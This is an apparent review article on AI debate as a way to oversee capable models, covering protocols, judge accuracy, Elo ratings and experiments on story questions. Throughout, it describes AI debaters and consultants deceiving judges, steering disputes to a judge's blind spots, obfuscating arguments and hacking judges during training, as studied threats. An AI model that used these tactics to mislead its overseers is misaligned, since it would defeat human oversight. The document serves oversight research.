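# Persuasive debaters and persuadable judges in AI debate experiments

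## How an AI debate works and how its outcome is measured

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the idea, and researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, computer code and science questions.

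Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether debate makes judges more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debates between language models (AI systems that produce text) raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of judges that were themselves language models from 48% to 76%. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that people judging questions about short stories did about as well without opposing arguments as with them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% but lowered that of a small language model judge, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

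Some of this is due to details that are easy to overlook. For instance, judges in the Parrish experiment could consult the story for up to five minutes, while those in the Khan experiment never saw it. The rest may depend on how persuasive the debaters were and how easy the judges were to persuade.

### The problem debate addresses

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful without necessarily being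 truthful, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out.

Irving and colleagues ask what a human supervisor can still do as tasks get harder. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Other tasks, such as steering a robot through a backflip, are too hard for the person to demonstrate, but they can still recognise a good result. On harder tasks still, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point it out, but the person must then judge whether the alleged flaw is real, and may need help with that too. In a debate, the systems keep objecting and replying until they reach a point the person can judge without help.

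"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of dispute instead of listing every merit of both places, so the judge has to assess only the point where it ends. The hope is that honest answers do better in this kind of exchange, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

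In 2018 no AI system could hold such an argument in ordinary language, let alone on a subject beyond its judge's understanding. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested experiments in which the debaters see something the judge cannot, so that greater knowledge stands in for greater reasoning ability. Several of the best-known experiments use this approach.

### One question, two debaters

Michael and colleagues turned the suggestion into a reading task that later studies copied. The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of comprehension questions about long texts, and concern science-fiction stories of several thousand words. The debaters can read the story but the judge cannot, and because the story is invented, general knowledge helps the judge little. Each question comes with the right answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had marked as the most tempting. Khan and colleagues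 kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that fewer than half of those with 45 seconds had, so the remaining questions have clear answers that take careful reading to find.

In one published transcript, two language models debated what part a girl called Teena plays in the first two chapters of a story, and a person judged. Each model argued for one of two answers. In both, Teena is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie. In answer A, which is correct, she joins him on a hike to prospect for uranium, and they find nothing and have lunch. In answer B, he uses the hike to teach her all about isotopes.

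The debate ran for three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. Debater A opened by quoting lines from the story about searching for most of the morning and eating sandwiches before going home. Debater B quoted Eddie on how scientists make elements radioactive by putting small pieces of them into an atomic pile, and presented this as part of the hike. In the second round, A replied that the explanation comes later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. B insisted that the hike was also a lesson and quoted more of Eddie's physics. In the third round, A argued again that the explanation comes later, and B answered that Teena goes on learning throughout the story. The judge chose A with 85% confidence because the discussion of isotopes seemed to take place at dinner.

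A program compares each quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marks it as verified if the words match exactly. The judge has instructions not to trust unverified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell. However, the check confirms only a quotation's wording, not its context. Nobody disputed that Eddie explains isotopes, but B's case depended on the false claim that he does so in the hills rather than at the dinner table. Only an opponent who had read the story could object to that.

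The rules vary between studies. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, and their judge comments after each round, states a probability for each answer and decides when to stop. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who finishes at 85% loses about 0.23 points if that answer is right and about 2.7 if it is wrong, which gives judges a reason to admit doubt. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried sequential turns, in which one debater sees the other's latest argument before replying.

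A larger change concerns who picks the answers. In the original proposal the debaters choose for themselves and may even agree, whereas most experiments assign one of them the wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, assign no answers at all. A proposer offers its own solution to a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge rules on the solution. (Some researchers also use the word "debate" for groups of models that discuss a problem and then vote. That technique has no judge and is a different thing.)

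### The same question with one adviser

Experimenters test what the opponent contributes to a debate by removing it, a setup called consultancy. A single adviser, the consultant, is assigned one of the two answers and tries to persuade the judge that it is correct, while the judge asks questions. Khan and colleagues allow the consultant 300 words a round, twice a debater's limit, so that the judge has as much to read as in a debate.

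A consultant who has to defend the isotope answer about Teena can quote Eddie's explanation word for word and say it happened on the hike. The judge may think to ask where the conversation took place, but the consultant chooses which lines to quote in reply and has an incentive to leave out the dinner. Khan and colleagues remark that a lone consultant could easily find convincing quotations for either answer.

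They also print a similar case, in which the question was why nobody in a small town knows a man called Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. When the judge asked directly whether he might be an interstellar visitor, the consultant cited more townspeople who had never heard of him and did not mention a passage about centuries of travel between star systems. The judge ended up favouring the false name, at 55%.

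Consultants defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Michael and colleagues chose this split to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the model misleads its raters on purpose. A judge who always believes the consultant would therefore score 50%.

This is a harsh comparison, since a real adviser would normally argue for the answer it thought right. In open consultancy, the adviser can do so. A judge who always agrees with the adviser is then right as often as the adviser is, for example 80% of the time. Debate could therefore beat ordinary consultancy but lose to open consultancy with the same models and judge. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy because having to argue for a falsehood can make the lone adviser artificially weak.

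### What the judge lacks, and what to compare it with

Hiding the story from the judge creates an information asymmetry, but the judge can otherwise be as capable as the debaters. In the Khan experiments, the judge could be the same model as the debaters, without access to the text. A judge may instead have less reasoning ability, as when a small model judges a larger model's solution to a mathematics problem that both can see in full. Judges may also have less expertise, like the members of the public whom Carro and colleagues asked about little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules).

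Judges need different help depending on which of these gaps they face. Verified quotations can give a judge who has not read the story the evidence they lack. A judge who sees the whole problem but cannot follow the reasoning needs help checking it, which more quotations will not provide. Such a judge can also ignore the debaters and answer alone. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues argued that future systems will probably exceed people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and that hiding a text from the judge does not represent this advantage very well.

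A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without baselines for comparison. The lower baseline is the judge's accuracy alone, with only the question and the two answers. The upper baseline is the judge's accuracy with full access to the story. If a judge scores 50% alone, 90% with the story and 70% after a debate, the debate has closed half the gap between the baselines. When no information is hidden from the judge, there is no upper baseline, and debate has to improve on the judge's unaided accuracy.

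Carro and colleagues asked each judge the question before and after the debate. They recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, which helps to explain the human judges' starting accuracy of 41.3%. Gemma, which answered with no planted belief, started at 72.3%. A debate that merely scrambled judges' opinions would pull any starting accuracy towards 50%, which would look like harm to a well-informed judge and help to a misinformed one. Gemma's fall to 47.5% is consistent with scrambling. The human judges' rise to 57.6% is a little more than scrambling would produce.

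### Win rate and Elo rating

Khan and colleagues measure judges by their accuracy and debaters by their win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer. The raw win rate is misleading because some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping answers in between, and the experimenters average the two results. For example, a debater that wins 70 out of 100 questions with one set of answers and 40 out of 100 with the other has an average win rate of 55%. It is more persuasive than its opponent, but by much less than you would conclude from the first set alone. Judges also read each transcript in both orders, because some favour whichever answer comes first.

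With more than two debaters, it helps to put everyone on one scale. Khan and colleagues, who introduced this measure to the debate experiments, borrowed the Elo rating from chess. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the expected win rate of the debater rated E1 is

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Equal ratings give each debater a predicted win rate of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated debater 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The 55% in the example corresponds to a lead of about 35 points. A computer finds the ratings that minimize the sum of squared differences between the predicted and observed win rates. Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the experimenters set one debater's rating to zero. The ratings are also specific to one judge, and a different judge may rank the same debaters differently.

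An experimenter can compute win rates and Elo ratings by counting verdicts, without knowing which verdicts were correct. Measuring judge accuracy requires an answer key, which nobody has in the situation for which Irving and colleagues designed debate. A developer in that situation could therefore select or train debaters for persuasiveness, but could not see directly whether the judge was getting more questions right. Experimenters can measure both persuasiveness and accuracy by using questions with known answers. They can also rate each debater twice, once when it argues for correct answers and once when it argues for incorrect ones. The debater's truth advantage is the first rating minus the second.

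Even when the correct answers are known, judge accuracy can make a debate protocol look better than it is. Khan and colleagues warn about debaters that concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, which they link to training that promotes honesty. If debaters always conceded in this situation, the judge would be right every time, and researchers would learn nothing about how the judge handles a determined liar. In this work, researchers measure accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side has the better debater. To measure persuasiveness by win rate, they need to pair different models, because a model wins 50% of debates against its own copy when each copy argues both answers.

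A judge's overall accuracy before and after a set of debates does not show how persuadable the judge is. A judge who scores 70% both times may have ignored every debate, or may have changed 20 of every 100 answers from wrong to right and another 20 from right to wrong. Comparing the judge's answers to each question before and after the debate distinguishes these cases.

### Debate for a verdict and debate as a reward

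Irving and colleagues were mainly interested in using debate to train AI systems, though one could also use it just to get answers, by accepting the verdict. In their proposal, the verdict is a reward, and over many debates each system becomes more likely to produce whatever wins. After training, a user can take the system's opening answer and skip the debate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a model through debate. (RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which an AI model does the rating.) The model plays both a generator that solves mathematics problems and a critic that attacks the solutions. A weaker model, which stays fixed, judges each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. In the main debate runs, the researchers use the correct answers only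 to measure progress. In a comparison run without a judge or critic, they reward the model for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough ceiling for what training with a judge could achieve.

A judge's mistake does more harm in training than when people only want a verdict, because it goes beyond one wrong answer and rewards the model for whatever caused the mistake. The model then learns to do more of it, which is how judge hacking starts. Many experiments, however, prompt existing models to debate without training them. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues called their own tests of this kind a proxy, since the theoretical guarantees cover only debaters whose training on the judge's signal has converged. Best-of-N sampling comes slightly closer to training. The model writes N arguments and a scoring model picks the one it scores highest, which imitates some of the pressure of training without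 changing the debating model.

### Capability profile and architecture

A system's architecture, the structure of its network, is separate from its capability profile, the mix of things it does well and badly. Nearly all the AI debaters and judges in recent experiments are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, but a bad result may reflect how a model was trained rather than a limit of transformers. If an experimenter trains one copy of a transformer to mark mathematics homework, with rewards for finding errors, and another to chat with customers, with rewards for keeping them happy, the two networks still have the same structure. Yet the homework marker may reject a smooth, faulty argument that the customer-service model accepts. If the customer-service model then judges debates poorly, its training is the most likely cause. To attribute the poor judging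 to architecture, an experimenter would need to compare networks of different designs with similar abilities and find that they still judged differently.

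## What theory predicts when a judge can be persuaded

### The assumption behind debate

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, a liar can expect an honest opponent to expose the lie, so each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, will come close to this equilibrium.

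The claim matters because it would let a weak judge settle very large questions. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many there are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

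The proof assumes that the judge gets the last step right and that Bob can find the false half. If a convincing lie is easier to produce than a refutation, the same training rewards lying. Irving and colleagues concede that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduced a mathematical framework for working out whether a given debate will favor honesty or lying. In practice, refuting a lie may be easier than producing one on some questions and harder on others, so it helps to measure how much debaters gain from honesty on average.

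### Two equal debaters

The truth advantage is such a measure. Call a debater's Elo rating C when it defends correct answers and W when it defends incorrect ones. If two copies of this debater argue against each other, the judge is right whenever the copy rated C wins. Putting these ratings into the formula that Khan and colleagues use for win rates gives

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − C)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage/400))

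Under the standard Elo formula, an advantage of zero points gives a 50% win rate, 100 points gives 64%, and 200 points gives 76%. Reaching 88%, the figure for human judges in the Khan experiment, would require an advantage of about 346 points.

In this formula, the judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between a debater's ratings on correct and incorrect answers. A debater rated 100 on correct answers and −100 on incorrect ones gives the judge 76% accuracy. If training adds 500 points to both ratings, the debater becomes far more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy stays at 76%. More persuasive debaters therefore make the judge more accurate if their ratings rise more on correct answers than on incorrect ones, as Khan and colleagues found in their reading task, and less accurate if their ratings rise more on incorrect answers.

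This works only if the debaters are evenly matched. If the honest debater has a rating of 200 on correct answers and a different debater, who is better at lying, has a rating of 200 on incorrect ones, the judge's accuracy falls back to 50%. If the liar's rating is 400, accuracy falls to 24%. Irving and colleagues also worried about this, and recommended self-play partly because it gives both sides the same abilities.

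Like judge accuracy, the truth advantage has to be compared with a baseline. A judge who ignored both debaters and answered 72% of questions correctly from general knowledge would still produce an advantage of 164 points, because debaters arguing for the correct answer would win 72% of the time.

### One adviser

In consultancy, let p be the chance that the judge accepts the answer of an adviser who is right, and q the chance that the judge accepts the answer of an adviser who is wrong. The judge is correct when accepting the first or rejecting the second. Since each case comes up half the time,

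judge accuracy = (p + 1 − q) / 2

A judge who accepts 95% of right advisers and 90% of wrong ones scores (0.95 + 0.10) / 2, or 52.5%. Very different judges can have the same score, so a score this low doesn't by itself mean that a judge is too easy to persuade.

| Judge | Accepts a right adviser | Accepts a wrong adviser | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes almost everyone | 95% | 90% | 52.5% |
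| Ignores the adviser | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Distrusts almost everyone | 15% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Often persuaded, mostly by right advisers | 95% | 30% | 82.5% |

Accuracy depends only on the difference between p and q, which reflects how well the judge tells right advisers from wrong ones. Their sum reflects how much the judge tends to side with advisers in general. The sum is 100% for a judge who ignores the adviser, because this judge agrees with a right adviser whenever they would have disagreed with a wrong one. The judge in the last row has a sum of 125%, so advisers sway this judge, but mostly towards the right answer. Making this judge harder to persuade could therefore lower accuracy.

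Psychologists use signal detection theory as a standard way to separate the two qualities. They convert p and q into positions on a bell curve and call the distance between them d′ (d-prime). It is about 0.4 for the judge in the first row and 2.2 for the judge in the last. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal for modelling human judges, recommends measuring d′ on the separate claims within a debate. A single transcript would then provide many measurements of the judge's sensitivity to truth, instead of just one from the final verdict.

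Shared persuasiveness does not cancel out in consultancy, because no opponent argues the other side. Suppose the judge's scepticism acts as an opponent with a fixed rating of zero. An adviser rated 100 when right and −100 when wrong persuades the judge 64% and 36% of the time, respectively, so accuracy is 64%. If both ratings rise by 400 points, the adviser succeeds 95% and 85% of the time. Accuracy drops to 55%, while a debate between two copies of the same adviser would still give 76%. This model leaves out a great deal, but it explains how the same increase in skill can reduce a judge's accuracy with one adviser without reducing it with two debaters.

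### Random and systematic error

The discussion so far has assumed that a judge has a fixed chance of being right. Real judges err for particular reasons, which matter once a debater can learn them. If a judge's attention wanders on a random tenth of questions, no debater can predict the mistakes, and asking again will usually correct them. But a judge who always trusts the debater with more technical vocabulary makes the same mistake each time, so a debater can learn to cause it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error.

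Suppose a judge rules correctly on 95 of 100 kinds of claim and always gets the other five wrong. On claims picked at random, the judge scores 95%. But debaters choose which point to dispute, and a liar who can move every dispute onto one of those five kinds will always win. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on supervising capable AI, Voudouris (2026) describes this as steering arguments towards the judge's cognitive blind spots.

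A small experiment in the original debate proposal shows that debate can greatly reduce a judge's errors while concentrating those that remain. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two programs then debated which digit an image contained by taking turns to reveal pixels, and the liar had to announce its false digit in advance. With the same classifier as judge, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels had been spread fairly evenly over the digits, but successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could not reveal blank pixels, so the honest one could not show the gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

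Irving returned to the problem in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The post assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, called ε (epsilon), and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may also overturn the judge's answers to any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If ε is 1%, Alice wins only if her argument would survive the worst possible 1% of errors. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

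The phrase "all questions" is a problem because people may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could bring them almost exclusively questions from that 1%. A reader of the post also objected that on a narrow topic, every relevant answer might fit inside Bob's 1%, letting him overturn everything Alice relies on. The reader asked how anyone could set ε without an answer key. One reply was to have larger teams of experts check a sample of answers. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That would keep the system useful but would not show that people's errors stay below the chosen level.

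### Why a jury might help

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as a defence against belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions one already believes. Condorcet's jury theorem, which *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) sets out in its modern form, provides theoretical support for this. If jurors decide independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%.

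Larger juries do worse when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. On a question where a common bias leaves each juror with only a 40% chance of being right, a jury of 11 is right 25% of the time and a jury of 101 about 2%. Voudouris, who proposes juries for debate, acknowledges that they help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify a bias that the jurors share. A dishonest debater facing a jury would therefore have good reason to look for biases that most people share.

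Even a mild tendency for jurors to err together eliminates most of the benefit of a large jury. If the errors of any two jurors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 101 jurors removes only as much random variation as averaging about five independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of AI judges, also concluded that jury size matters less than the independence of the jurors' errors. *RoPoLL* (2026), a mathematical analysis of panels of AI judges, adds that averaging scores cannot remove the bias of corrupted members, however large the panel is. It recommends a way of combining scores that limits the influence of bad judges, but this method relies on a competent majority, so it would not help against an error that most of the panel makes.

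### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can sometimes win even when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem and credit Barnes with describing it in 2020. The dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard pieces. Everyone can tell that at least one piece is wrong, but nobody can find it with reasonable effort.

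Their example concerns a very large number that is the product of two large primes. The Miller-Rabin test, a fast calculation, shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one range, but to identify it he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for numbers of this kind. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a range about which Alice told the truth, and the judge will correctly rule in her favour.

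This means a judge can reach accurate verdicts on small claims and still get the whole question wrong. The earlier prime-counting debate worked because Bob had unlimited computing power and could always find the false half. With limited computing power, the advantage of arguing for the truth can disappear even when nobody has fooled the judge about anything the judge checked. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem also arose spontaneously in Barnes's earlier experiments.

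The proposed remedy is prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is, rather than find the flaw. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error. They repeat the process on the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge.

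In the prime example, simplified to a single flaw, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each has a 10% chance of being the one. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range she picks probably contains no factor, and Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten more, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so her obfuscation gains her almost nothing.

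Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this in general with computing effort comparable to the prover's, as long as the prover makes only a few claims at each step. Going from five claims a step to ten multiplies their bound on Bob's effort by about 65,000.

The larger burden is on honest provers. Bob can defeat an argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its parts, so Alice needs an argument that can withstand such doubts. The paper calls this property stability. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing whenever each of its claims has at most an ε probability of being wrong. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Overturning the majority would mean discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives a ρ of 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance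 of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, even if the errors are connected. An argument with 50 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 50, and 2% doubt about each step could be enough to defeat it. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are true, unless the prover can find a more stable one for the same conclusion.

The theory is still changing. A July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a later protocol in which the challenger only has to pick claims on which the conclusion depends heavily, without knowing which claim is false. It also proves that this approach cannot efficiently handle less stable arguments as long as the protocol treats human judgement as a black box that debaters can consult but not examine. These proofs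 take the human's final answer as the standard of truth, so they do not address blind spots in the judge.

### The skill gap between judge and debater

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ask how likely oversight is to succeed when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a Houdini that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating for its role, and the usual Elo formula converts the difference between the ratings into the Guard's chance of winning. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini succeeds 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general ability. Below some minimum ability, a player does badly and small improvements make no difference. Above it, skill at the game rises linearly with ability until it levels off, as it does in noughts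 and crosses once both players know how to force a draw. The lower plateau fits an idea that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces to Irving and Askell, that debate improves on a judge's own ability only once the judge is competent enough to follow it. Above that minimum, a weaker judge may have more to gain from further argument. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round of rebuttal helped a weakened judge more than their standard one.

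In the debate version of the game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges with more general ability did better, while the debaters' rating stayed flat as their general ability rose. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because debaters argue against each other. Their abilities also cancel in the formula for two equal debaters. On another set of questions, both ratings were mostly flat, so more general ability does not always make a better judge.

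Engels and colleagues also consider oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose skill rises point for point with general ability, and the rules give the Guard an advantage that exactly offsets a 400-point gap in ability. Overseeing across the whole gap in one stage then succeeds 50% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Without that advantage, one stage succeeds 9% of the time and two stages 6%. For a 400-point gap, they estimate a 51.7% success rate for debate with the best number of stages, compared with 10.0% for spotting malicious code that a model has hidden in a program.

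Debate is the best of the four games Engels and colleagues studied, but a method that fails almost half the time would be a poor safeguard on its own. The estimate also depends on describing the judge's skill with a single number, which can predict how the judge will do against typical opponents but misses the case where a trained debater has learned to exploit one weakness in an otherwise excellent judge. Engels and colleagues explicitly leave out the possibility that some positions are easier to argue for, whether or not they are true.

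### Accepting answers on the strength of checks

Another way to limit persuasion is to stop relying on the judge's overall impression. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a procedure in which a person questions a single model but counts only the results of specific checks. Each check must have a known minimum chance of failing if the claim is false, whatever the model writes. The person accepts the claim after enough passes and rejects it at the first failure, so eloquence affects the decision only if it changes the result of a check.

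A quick randomised test can catch a wrong answer to a matrix multiplication at least half the time. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests, if the person carries them out correctly. But people make mistakes, so each extra test gives a correct answer another chance to fail. If a correct answer passes each test 98% of the time, it survives five tests 90% of the time but twenty tests only 67% of the time. Zhang and colleagues account for these mistakes in their guarantees and work out how many checks a person can run before too many correct answers are rejected.

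The guarantee depends on how reliable the checks are, and many disputed questions have no check with a known failure rate. Even without a formal guarantee, checking seems to protect judges. In tests on code and logic problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that the results depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge verified the criticism instead of deferring to it.

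## Experiments that vary the debater's persuasiveness

Researchers cannot predict from theory whether extra skill will help debaters more when they argue for right answers or for wrong ones, so they have compared debaters of different strengths, mostly on the QuALITY stories. The first attempts used human writers and found that their arguments did not help judges.

### Evidence with and without arguments

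Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to defend right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three passages from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story for each question. They saw the story alone, the story with both writers' passages, or the story with both the passages and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the passages but no arguments.

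One possible reason was that the writers had not answered each other. In a follow-up the same year, Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, extended the time limit to five minutes and let judges abstain. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and the passages, 72.8% when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they had the counter-arguments too. These small differences could easily be due to chance. Poor writing does not seem to explain the result, since two readers graded a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

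However, the judges who saw no arguments still saw passages that writers for both sides had chosen, so they already had much of the evidence that a debate would have brought out. The experiments tested whether the prose around that evidence added anything, and it did not.

### Human debaters against GPT-4

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 participants who could argue well, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. In some sessions GPT-4 argued in place of people, but the judges were always human and never saw the story. Across 413 sessions, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% of the time after questioning a single human consultant. With GPT-4, they were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% of the time with a consultant, but this difference was not reliable.

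Much of GPT-4's weakness came from how it used quotations. The rules allowed up to 500 characters of quotation a round in both debate and consultancy. Human debaters together revealed 362 characters of new text per round, while GPT-4 debaters revealed 127. In GPT-4's debates, 35% of the quoted material had already appeared, compared with 3% in human debates. In consultancy, the figures were 26% and 2%. Repeated quotations give no new information to a judge who cannot see the story, and judges complained that they could not reliably get GPT-4 to produce new quotations. They also rated it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. A second GPT-4 debater therefore gave the judge little new evidence and little criticism of the first.

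GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that this is because clumsy lies give a dishonest consultant away, while judges always remain somewhat suspicious of an honest one.

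These figures fit the formula for a single adviser. Judges accepted GPT-4's answer 74% of the time when it was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. With human consultants, judges were 74% accurate overall and accepted wrong answers 40% of the time. If right and wrong answers were equally common, judges must have accepted right answers about 88% of the time. Judges were less accurate with human consultants because the consultants' persuasive advantage over GPT-4 was larger for wrong answers (27 points) than for right ones (about 14 points).

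Michael and colleagues see a pattern here in which greater skill improves debate and worsens consultancy. Average judge accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change is statistically significant. The team also introduced consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the study, so the conditions differed in more than the debaters' skill.

Their review of the judges' mistakes also supports the idea. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which better debaters should do less often. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which should become harder as consultants improve. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the review cannot show how much that would matter.

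### Twenty debaters on one scale

People and GPT-4 provide only two levels of debating skill, so Khan and colleagues looked for a trend by entering 20 AI debaters in a tournament. The debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two generations of Claude. Some simply wrote an argument, while others used best-of-N sampling, with N as high as 32, or revised their argument after another model criticised it.

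In best-of-N sampling, GPT-4-Turbo read each of a debater's N candidate arguments without seeing the story. Each argument appeared next to a placeholder reply in which the opponent only insisted on being right. The debater then used the argument that made GPT-4-Turbo most likely to choose that debater's answer. No step used the answer key, so debaters with wrong answers received the same help as debaters with right ones.

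The tournament paired debaters with similar records, following the Swiss system used in chess. Over four rounds, the debaters played 40 matches on 291 questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions and measured how often the judge was right.

Debaters won more often when arguing for the correct answer. As their overall rating rose, both this advantage and the judge's accuracy increased. The same trend appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, although those judges were less accurate and separated good debaters from bad ones less clearly. With the best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo on both sides, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time. It scored 48% without the debate or the story and 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed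 roughly 60% of the gap.

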